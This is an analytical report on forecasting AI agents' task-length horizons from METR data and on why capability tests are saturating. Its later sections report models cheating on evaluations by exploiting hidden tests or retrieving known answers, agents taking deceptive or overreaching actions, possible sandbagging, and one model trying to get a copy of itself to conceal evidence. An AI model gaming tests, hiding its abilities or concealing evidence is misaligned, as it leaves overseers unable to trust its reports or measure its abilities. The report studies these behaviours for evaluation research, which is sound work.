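METR had already examined one of the internal models behind these scores, Claude Mythos 5.2. On 23 September, it judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this. METR (2026) published these observations on 9 November, in a summary that Anthropic could review and edit.

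The main experimental evidence was the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR also relied on a questionnaire answered by Anthropic and an interview with one of its researchers. For the preceding model, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had received scores on 212 benchmarks and ten business days of access. It had also used a test of conceptual reasoning and Sunlight, a task that involves open-ended research and writing a report.

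None of this evidence establishes a time horizon for Mythos 5.2. The speedrun measures how much an agent can improve a program, and converting that improvement into a task length would require knowing how long people take to achieve it. The judgment about full automation is compatible with a twofold acceleration, because agents can take over much of the coding and monitoring while people still choose the experiments. OpenAI's records are consistent with this division of work, since high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what its researchers' agents wrote.

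### What the companies have to gain

Companies choose which of their records to publish, and some measures are more flattering than others. Anthropic said that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day as before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity because it doesn't account for the quality of the code.

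In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Extending October's success curve to a task of three eight-hour days gives a success rate of about 17% without intervention. This is consistent with the announcement, because the definition allows human direction and doesn't specify a success rate, but a reader of the announcement would probably expect a higher one.

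Anthropic has reasons to favor both high and low estimates of how much AI speeds up its progress. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment appeared. Fast-improving models appeal to investors. But Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the rate of progress, compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, so the company also has a reason to prefer an estimate below that threshold.

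In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR could read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

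## Why task length might grow exponentially, and how far the trend can be extended

Knowing why METR's line has been roughly straight so far makes it safer to extend. The simplest explanation is that a long task gives an agent many chances to fail, so a small drop in its error rate lets it complete much longer tasks.

### Small errors and long tasks

Suppose a task has *n* steps, an agent fails each step with probability *e*, the failures are independent, and a single failure ruins the task. The agent then succeeds with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. Setting this to 50% gives the horizon in steps:

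*n* = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *e*) ≈ 0.69 / *e*

With an error rate of 1% the horizon is 69 steps, and with 0.5% it is 138. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so if the error rate halves at regular intervals, task length grows exponentially.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can hide progress. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the horizon but barely changes the score on a test of single steps. A further gain of just a quarter of a percentage point doubles the horizon again.

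In their experiment, models got a dictionary that gives each word a number, then had to add up the numbers for a list of words. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so a model can fail only by carrying out the steps wrongly. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 steps in one reply with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could handle 432. By the formula, GPT-5 makes one error in about 9,800 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 makes one in about 1,900. Both get more than 99.9% of steps right, yet GPT-5 can do tasks five times as long.

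*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) connects the error rate to time through training compute. In language models, error tends to fall as a power of training compute, so each halving of the error rate takes the same multiple of compute. Companies have increased compute by a roughly constant factor every year, so the error rate should halve and the horizon should double at regular intervals.

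This explains the exponential shape but not the speed. Fogelson and colleagues put the multiple at about 90, based on published scaling results. They also use growth rates of about 4.1 times a year for training compute and 2.8 times a year for algorithmic efficiency, so effective compute grows about 11-fold a year and a 90-fold increase would take 22 months. METR's original doubling time was seven months, in which effective compute grows only about fourfold. Something other than the fall in error from larger training runs must have contributed a great deal. The obvious candidates are reinforcement learning, better tools and a greater ability to fix mistakes.

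### A half-life for AI agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applies the same idea without counting steps, by assuming that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute the task would take a human. The agent's 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

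In Ord's model, the half-life also determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. All of them double at the same rate, as METR found for its 50% and 80% horizons. But METR's 50% horizons are about five times as long as its 80% horizons, while the model predicts about three times. Real success rates therefore fall earlier than the model predicts and then decline more slowly.

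Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. Hamilton's curve has an extra parameter, *k*, which equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is lower if the rate falls as tasks get longer. It came out at around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. The table compares the three curves for a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours:

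| | Constant failure rate | METR's curve (*b* = 0.6) | Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 35 minutes | 12 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 hours | 8 hours | 6 hours |
| Success on an 80-hour task | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| Success on a 160-hour task | 6% | 23% | 20% |

METR's curve and Hamilton's are similar on long tasks, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of six. In Hamilton's own fits, the horizons differed by a factor of about 20, and METR's curve fit slightly better overall. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain, although much useful work requires that level of reliability.

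A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make an agent's failure rate seem to fall as a task goes on, even if the rate is constant within every task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a falling failure rate therefore can't show that agents become more reliable the further they get into a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and eight hours on the other half. It succeeds on 55% of two-hour tasks overall, so a single constant failure rate would predict 30% success at four hours. The actual success rate is 38%, because most of the successes at that length come from the easier tasks.

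Zhao also tested whether the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through chains of simple arithmetic. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when the chain continued to 48. A second model showed a larger drop on longer chains. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to have been the main cause. These exercises are very different from METR's tasks, but they show that step errors can depend on the length of the whole task, which the simple formula rules out.

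The growth trend depends less on the shape of the curve than on whether that shape stays the same from model to model. Hamilton found that *k*, which sets the shape, changed little over the years while the overall failure rate fell. As long as that continues, horizons at every success rate will double at the same pace.

### What recovery from errors changes

In the step-error formula a mistake is fatal, but a competent worker notices most mistakes and fixes them. If an agent repairs a share *r* of its errors, only *e*(1 − *r*) of its steps go fatally wrong, and the horizon becomes 0.69 / (*e*(1 − *r*)). With an error rate of 1%, the horizon grows like this:

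| Share of errors repaired | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 69 steps |
| 50% | 139 steps |
| 90% | 693 steps |
| 95% | 1,386 steps |

If an agent recovers from 95% of its mistakes instead of 90%, its horizon doubles, even though it makes just as many mistakes. If its error rate also halved, the horizon would quadruple. Better recovery could therefore explain why horizons have grown much faster than the growth calculated from training compute.

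There is some evidence that recovery improved at about the right time. Sinha and colleagues edited models' chat histories to include a chosen share of wrong answers. When models answered without reasoning, they made more new mistakes if the history contained more old ones, and this was true of larger models too. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Kwa and colleagues likewise found that o1 repeated failed actions much less often than GPT-4. But neither study measured what share of errors agents repair on long tasks, and a model can ignore old mistakes without repairing them.

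Ord suggests that people may be better than AI at correcting failed subtasks. In METR's data, human contractors succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, their success rate would have been below 1% on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. However, the group mixed people of different ability, which would also flatten the curve, as a mixture of tasks does.

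### Reasons to expect slower growth

If compute drives the trend, the trend should slow when companies can no longer increase compute so quickly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates by how much. In its model, the time horizon depends on training compute and on the quality of algorithms, which improve through experiments that also require compute. Horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady rates until 2025, so the model implies that the two growth rates are proportional, and that halving the growth rate of compute would double the horizon's doubling time.

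They checked this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share training methods. The logarithm of the horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but levelled off somewhat among the largest models. They don't consider the test decisive, and most of these horizons were converted from benchmark scores.

OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute growth will slow from about 2028. In the model, this delays a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033. The delay at 80% success is longer, at seven years, because more of the required doublings fall in the slow period.

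These dates assumed the old seven-month doubling time. At the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues now estimate, the 50% horizon would already be longer than one month when the projected slowdown begins, so the slowdown would affect only longer horizons. The faster growth also casts doubt on the model, because the rate of compute growth would have had to nearly double too for the two rates to stay proportional. The proportionality is a reasonable guide to what happens if nothing else changes, but much of the recent speed-up probably came from something other than faster compute growth.

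Reinforcement learning may be part of that something else, and companies can move existing compute into it only once. But it did not produce a sudden leap. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by the middle of 2025. GPT-5 came out that August with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and Greenblatt estimated that horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year. Gains that arrive gradually may also fade gradually, and the slowdown would then take several models to appear on METR's chart.

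Training on long tasks is another possible limit. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts at tasks that software can grade. Based on the UK AI Security Institute's figures, one attempt at a week-long task uses about as many tokens as a thousand attempts at hour-long tasks. If the reward comes only at the end, the week-long attempt still gives only one pass-or-fail result.

Yet models already do some very long tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check are about 20 times as long as on METR's suite. The author had expected them to be four times as long. A shortage of long training tasks may therefore matter much less where an agent can check its own work easily and cheaply.

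### Reasons to expect faster growth

AI could shorten the doubling time by speeding up AI research, and METR thinks this is already happening at Anthropic. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages: more capable models do more research work, more work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. Progress keeps accelerating only if the loop as a whole is strong enough, so one weak stage can stop the acceleration.

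Davidson now considers the first stage much stronger than before, because a moderate rise in capability seems to have greatly increased the amount of research work AI can do. The second stage is less certain, because more labour will add little if researchers run out of compute for experiments. Davidson argues that a twofold speed-up without such a bottleneck rules out the most pessimistic views, but that compute could still become a constraint later. Tadepalli objects that Anthropic probably increased its compute for experiments as well. This weakens Davidson's argument, because if compute did increase, the speed-up doesn't show how much labour can add when compute is fixed.

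Small changes in the doubling time have large effects if they accumulate. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months. At a constant doubling time, ten doublings take 36 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, ten take 23 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after three years. If each takes 10% longer, ten take 57 months. But the first three doublings take 9.8 months in the accelerating case and 11.9 in the slowing one. Given the uncertainty in individual horizons, nobody could tell these cases apart from METR's chart until well into 2027 at the earliest.

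Another argument is that horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially if AI is ever to match human experts on tasks of any length. Such an AI would have an infinite horizon, which a quantity that doubles at regular intervals never reaches. The argument can't be used to predict when growth would speed up. An infinite horizon is also a higher standard than people meet on METR's tests, where human contractors themselves have a finite horizon. AI could therefore match people at every length METR can test while its own horizon was still finite.

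Cotra gives a more concrete reason to expect the trend to bend upward soon. A month-long project is much easier to divide among several people than an hour of debugging, and a project of several years nearly always should be divided. If agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and divide a larger project among the rest. Cotra's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence also mentions a METR colleague's proposal to measure difficulty by how long a team would need. If that is the better measure, horizons based on one person's time should start to grow faster than exponentially at about the lengths the best models have now reached.

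The step-error model shows why dividing a project could help so much. An agent with a 50% chance on each of ten parts completes all ten on the first try about once in a thousand projects. If a manager can recognise failures and allow up to five independent attempts at each part, the chance rises to 73%. This calculation depends on the attempts being independent, but GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of METR's tasks close to its horizon, and a single part like that would stop the project. Cotra also doubts that the approach will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

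### Extrapolating to a month of work

In May 2026, METR considered its measurements reliable up to 16 hours. A 16-hour horizon would have to double 3.4 times, or log₂(167/16), to reach a working month of 167 hours. The table also starts from 40 hours, roughly the horizon of the best models in METR's November update. The last column shows how much longer the 80% horizon would take to reach the same length if it stays at a fifth of the 50% horizon.

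| Doubling time | 16 to 167 hours | 40 to 167 hours | Extra time for 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 24 months | 14 months | 16 months |
| 4.3 months | 15 months | 9 months | 10 months |
| 3.6 months | 12 months | 7 months | 8 months |

Counting from May 2026 for the first starting point and November 2026 for the second, the trend reaches a one-month horizon between about mid-2027 and spring 2028. At 80% success, the range is roughly early 2028 to September 2029. If the starting horizon were off by a factor of two, these dates would shift by only one doubling time. Because the extrapolation is so short, the trend would have to break soon and sharply to shift the dates by years.

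The kind of task matters about as much as the doubling time. Redwood Research estimates that horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies are a third to a half as long as those on METR's suite, a much smaller gap than Naam found at 80% success. At the current rate, that gap would add four to six months to the time needed to reach a given horizon. On the easily checked software tasks, a horizon 20 times as long as 40 hours, or 800 hours, is already well past a working month.

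Longer extrapolations are much less reliable. Going from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings, or between 20 and 39 months at the rates in the table. In that time, compute growth could slow, AI could change the pace of research, or long projects could turn out to be collections of shorter ones. Each of these could affect the forecast more than whether the doubling time is 3.6 or 7 months.

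### How earlier forecasts have fared

METR's original trend was too slow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and doubling every seven months would have brought the best models to eight hours by November 2026, but they reached about 40. Extrapolating from the faster growth of the most recent models at the time would have been much more accurate, since a four-month doubling time gives 38 hours. Greenblatt's expectation for the middle of 2025, which added a large jump to the trend, was too high.

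By March 2026, Cotra thought the January forecast for the end of the year (a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of 40) was much too low. Of 19 tasks longer than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once, and Cotra now guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by December. METR's November figure is about 40 hours, at the top of the January range. Reaching 100 hours would take almost five more months at the current rate, so the March guess now looks too high, although METR has since changed its tasks.

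The best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the nonprofit AI Futures Project in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen between the spring of 2028 and the spring of 2029. The estimate depends on which of the scenario's many predictions the forecasters count, and some of them also wrote the scenario.

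The group's forecasts have moved quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

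By then the group had stopped relying on time horizons alone. It is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and forecasters disagree strongly about how far the trend will bend upward. The group's preferred alternative is to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo assumed that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The weak point of this method is that nobody knows the current speed-up well. Starting from 1.2 times, near the top of METR's developer trial, moves the date to the spring of 2029, while starting from the fourfold speed-up in an Anthropic staff survey moves it to the autumn of 2027.

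The latest update, on 10 November 2026, forecasts much faster progress. Lifland and colleagues converted METR's assessment of Anthropic into a 1.7-fold speed-up of overall progress due to AI, which is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

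Several simple extrapolations in the update support dates from the middle of 2027 to the middle of 2028, but METR's assessment was the biggest influence. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Either that model was badly wrong or the new estimate is too high, and Lifland and colleagues mostly conclude that the model was wrong. However, METR's range for Anthropic's total acceleration starts at 1.3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of an acceleration that small, it contributes a speed-up of only about 1.24 times. The forecasts also assume that companies do not deliberately slow down.

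## Where capability tests run out: missing long tasks and cheating

Forecasts based on the time horizon start from the best current models' horizon, which became hard to measure in 2026. METR's suite had too few tasks that the strongest models failed, and some successes on long tasks came from cheating. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' November update describes capabilities as both improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

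### Above the longest tasks

A 50% horizon is easiest to measure when a suite has many tasks both shorter and longer than it. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, METR has to extend the fitted curve past them to find where it would cross 50%. The table shows the effect for an imaginary suite whose longest tasks take four hours, using METR's typical slope of 0.6.

| Success on four-hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon |
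|---|---|
| 45% | 3.2 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours |
| 55% | 5 hours |
| 80% | 20 hours |
| 85% | 30 hours |
| 90% | 51 hours |
| 95% | 120 hours |

When a model's success rate is near 50%, a change of ten percentage points changes its horizon by a factor of 1.6, but between 85% and 95% the same change makes a fourfold difference. The slope also matters at these higher rates. A model that solves 85% of the four-hour tasks has a horizon of 18 hours if the slope is 0.8 and 58 hours if it is 0.45, while a model that solves half of them has a four-hour horizon whatever the slope.

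In the spring of 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or more. With so few tasks, luck can change the result a great deal. More than a third of the time, an agent with a 50% chance of solving each of the five would solve either at most one or at least four.

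The interval for Mythos Preview is narrower than the one for Claude Opus 4.6, which ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but this doesn't mean METR measured the newer model better. The interval comes from resampling the tasks METR has, so it doesn't reflect how a model would do on longer ones. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and that warning is a better guide than the interval.

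Single tasks were already affecting the estimates before that. METR's Joel Becker told the journalist Timothy Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. (METR later corrected the 14.5 to about 12.) Lee (2026) concludes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could have been real or a statistical artefact.

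Lee also points out that METR's measure saturates differently from an ordinary benchmark. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores stall at around 93%. The best models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, which makes the saturation easy to see. A time horizon has no maximum, so when METR's suite saturates, the estimate keeps rising and the interval around it widens. A reader who looks only at the points on the chart may not notice.

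### Full tests in a safety assessment

Companies run into the same problem when they check a model for dangerous abilities before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a test made up of capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which an agent must break into a program or system to retrieve a hidden string. The original set was almost completely saturated, so OpenAI collected 63 harder challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex, a model from February 2026, had rarely solved. By July, Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, scored 96.7% on the new set.

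Saturation is harder to recognise when scores level off well below 100%. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, GPT-5 had a length-adjusted score of 57.7 and Sol had 57.0, which looks like no progress in a year. But on HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' questions, the score rose from 46.2 to 60.5. OpenAI believes the older test is close to a "noise ceiling", where the remaining differences between scores are mostly noise, and recommends the newer one.

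OpenAI gives a similar explanation for two biology tests on which its new models did worse than GPT-5.5. The explanation seems less certain here, because the best score on one of the tests was only 48%. Models may have reached the highest score they can get on that test because the remaining questions are faulty or ambiguous, but the test may also be working properly, with the small decline due to chance. The other test has 60 questions, so one answer changes the score by 1.7 percentage points. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to check whether the questions that models miss have clear correct answers.

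### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR evaluated Sol in June 2026, before its release, and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the agent exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In some runs, Sol obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer instead of doing the work.

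METR normally marks these runs as failures. For Sol, it also calculated what the horizon would be under two other rules:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. That gap is 4.6 doublings, or more than 16 months of progress at the latest doubling time of 3.6 months. The middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time human work.

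Dropping the suspicious runs removes the data METR most needs. An agent has little reason to cheat on a task it can easily do, so cheating is most common on hard tasks. In Sol's case, METR had no runs left for several long tasks. The remaining tasks are mainly ones the agent could do without cheating or failed without cheating.

Suppose a suite has ten tasks of about 16 hours, and an agent solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the five cheating runs are dropped and 80% if they count as successes. With a slope of 0.6, these rates give horizons of 6, 26 and 79 hours. The 26-hour horizon is also based on only five tasks, while the other two use all ten.

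Counting cheating as failure measures what the agent accomplished within the rules. This probably understates what it could do, because it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it had tried. If cheating counts as success, the score measures how often the agent gets past the scoring program, which also takes skill, but not necessarily the skill the task was meant to test. For someone deciding how much work to delegate, counting cheating as failure is the most useful, since a faked result is at least as bad as a failure.

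METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend, that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, doubling times between 110 and 196 days would put the best models at 20 to 29 hours by the end of June, within the intervals for the first two rules. Judging Sol partly from the trend is reasonable when assessing the risk of one release, but Sol can't then serve as evidence that the trend has continued.

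METR also thinks cheating rates depend on the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks. Clearer rules might therefore have given Sol a different horizon without any change to the model. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says their review did not change any of its conclusions.

### Cheating in other results

Sol was an extreme case, but the scoring rule had mattered before. METR's horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 5.7 hours with cheating counted as failure, as Smith reported on the website gentic.news, and about 13 hours with cheating counted as success. The first figure is well below Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours and the second is slightly above it, although a fair comparison with the second would also count any cheating by Opus as success.

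The measured growth from GPT-5.4 to Sol depends even more on the scoring rule. The horizon doubled once under the strict rule, from 5.7 to 11.3 hours, and more than four times under the lenient one, from 13 to over 270 hours. A constant rate of cheating would mainly shift the trend up or down, but a rising rate makes the slope depend on how METR scores cheating.

Agents used inside AI companies also cheated. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's summary of the report, at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on tasks that take people eight hours or more involved cheating. If an agent appears to succeed on 60% of such tasks, removing 16% of the successes lowers its success rate to about 50%. With a slope of 0.6, the uncorrected horizon would be 1.6 times as long as the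 corrected one.

The "at least" is necessary because reviewers can exclude only the cheating they find. METR (2026) adds in its June progress report that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks or appear to complete them. However, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

NIST, the US standards agency, links such cheating to reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for using any loophole that produces a passing result. Long tasks probably make this worse because they offer more opportunities to find a loophole, and because a model is less likely to succeed honestly and so gains more by cheating.

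Other tests have had the same trouble. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs. The survey also describes how the company Cursor reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro. An AI auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known solution in 63% of its successful attempts. If a model scored 80% on a benchmark and retrieved 63% of its correct solutions, it would have worked out the answer itself on only about 30% of the problems. That would be a lower bound on its ability, since it might have been able to solve some of the others without retrieving the solution.

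### The price of longer tasks

Adding longer tasks would bring the middle of the curve back within the suite's range. By one estimate, getting two human timings for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialists' time (2 × 50 × 32) and cost more than a million dollars, or over $300 an hour. Lee says METR pays programmers a minimum of $50 an hour, and at that rate the wages would come to $160,000. But specialists who can do a week of difficult work in an unfamiliar project may well cost much more.

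Failed attempts add to the total hours. Nearly half the attempts in METR's earlier timings failed, and at that rate it takes about four attempts to get two successful timings. That could double the 3,200 hours, although some people would give up early and add less time.

Recruiting people may be a bigger obstacle than money. Lee calculates that a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, which an organisation like METR can afford, but doubts that enough experienced programmers would take part, because many would have to leave their jobs for several weeks.

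The suite also needs longer tasks as models improve. If the horizon grows tenfold a year, so does the number of human hours needed to time each task near the horizon. If designing, testing and timing new tasks takes six months, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months more than triples in that time, so tasks aimed at today's best models are too short by the time they are ready. This partly happened to MirrorCode, which models had begun to saturate while its developers were still working on it.

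### Cheaper ways to extend the range

Test builders can avoid most of the cost by asking experts to estimate the human times, as METR did for most of the longest tasks in its January suite and for most of TH2. But estimates can be wrong, and only a successful attempt proves that a task can be done with the instructions and tools provided. If nobody has completed a task, an agent's failure may mean that the task is faulty.

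AI could also help build the tasks, although the unusable evaluation designs that Newsroom America reported suggest that models can't yet do this alone. Starting from existing work is more promising. In MirrorCode, the original program determines the correct output, so a computer can score weeks of work without anyone writing a marking scheme. The results apply to tasks with a complete specification and a ready-made check, and agents already have unusually long horizons on such tasks. MirrorCode would therefore make it possible to measure longer tasks of this kind but reveal little about other work.

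Open-ended tasks judged by people have no fixed ceiling. OpenAI used one of these, VulnLMP, to assess whether Sol had reached the highest risk level in its safety framework. The model searched for unknown weaknesses in widely used, well-protected software, sometimes for several days. It found credible leads but turned none of them into a complete working attack, which OpenAI attributes mainly to poor judgment about which leads to pursue. This result is more informative than another score of 97% because it shows what the model still lacked.

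But an open-ended test produces a description, not the number needed to measure a trend. Its results also depend on how long the agent runs, how much computing power it gets and what its supervisors do. In some of the VulnLMP campaigns, for example, people redirected the work. Real unsolved problems are hard to reuse, like the research paper in Epoch's InnovationEval, because later models may have seen the solution in training.

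Combined indices such as the Epoch Capabilities Index don't require data on how long tasks take humans, and Epoch can add harder benchmarks as models near the top scores on old ones. But these indices inherit the faults of the benchmarks they combine, including published answers that models can retrieve. A high rank also doesn't show what a model can do at work, as Hong found with the two models at the top of Epoch's index.

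Of these substitutes, open-ended tests are best for deciding whether a particular model has a dangerous ability, and an index is probably best for tracking the general direction of progress. Only longer tasks with measured human times can directly extend METR's trend, but they are the most expensive to produce.

### Tests with plenty of room

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes that tests are running out, pointing out that AI models are far from saturating those that demand high reliability. METR's own data support this. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of just over one hour. METR has many tasks longer than that, so the 80% horizon is still well within the range its suite can measure, although the estimate is sensitive to a few failures on short tasks.

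OpenAI's assessment also includes tests that Sol has not saturated. Sol scored 43.5% on a set of questions about faulty laboratory protocols, below the 54% that OpenAI uses to represent a strong expert. On a test of predicting how well modified viral shells would package genetic material, it scored 0.529, almost the same as GPT-5.5's 0.528 and below the threshold of 0.6. Saturation therefore affects particular tests, including many of the best known, but not everything researchers know how to measure.

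High reliability is also difficult to test because it takes a large set of tasks with almost no errors in them. MMLU, which has errors in 6.5% of its questions, can't show that a model is 99% reliable, because a model that answered every sound question correctly would still appear to fall short.

Marcus's point is strongest on whether AI can replace a worker, because an employer needs consistent results. It is much less reassuring about misuse. If an attacker's agent has a 10% chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt, it has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. This agent would score very low on a reliability test. To rule out such an attack, testers need to know what the agent can do occasionally, and tests run out of hard enough tasks to measure that before they run out of tasks to measure what it can do reliably.

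### Models that recognise a test

A low score is evidence of a limit only if the model answered as well as it could. Sometimes the reason it didn't is obvious. On OpenAI's 60-question biology test, GPT-5.4 scored 65%, but it declined to answer some questions fully. Counting those answers as correct would raise its score to 83.8%. The true figure is between the two, and OpenAI reports both because the lower one alone could understate the model's ability.

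A model that recognises a test could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This would be harder to detect than a refusal, since a deliberate mistake can look like an accidental one. Models do recognise some tests. METR saw substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the test environment when it evaluated Sol. MIRI describes an Anthropic analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, in which Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and searched for the benchmark's answers. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failures.

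These cases show that a tester can no longer assume a model behaves as it would if it took the task for real work. They don't show sandbagging, though. In the BrowseComp case, recognising the test helped the model score higher, and METR's observation doesn't show that Sol held anything back.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested doesn't show how often it recognises a test. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, a safety organisation with early access to Sol, found the model far less likely than GPT-5.5 to say it was being tested. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so. A low score would be more trustworthy only in the first case.

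METR finds it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was crude and visible, because OpenAI caught and reported it, which suggests that OpenAI would also catch more serious problems. But METR would not necessarily be reassured if a later model misbehaved less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared with METR, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. OpenAI's reports therefore seem to be good evidence that it can catch clumsy cheating, but weak evidence that it would catch cheating a model is good at hiding.

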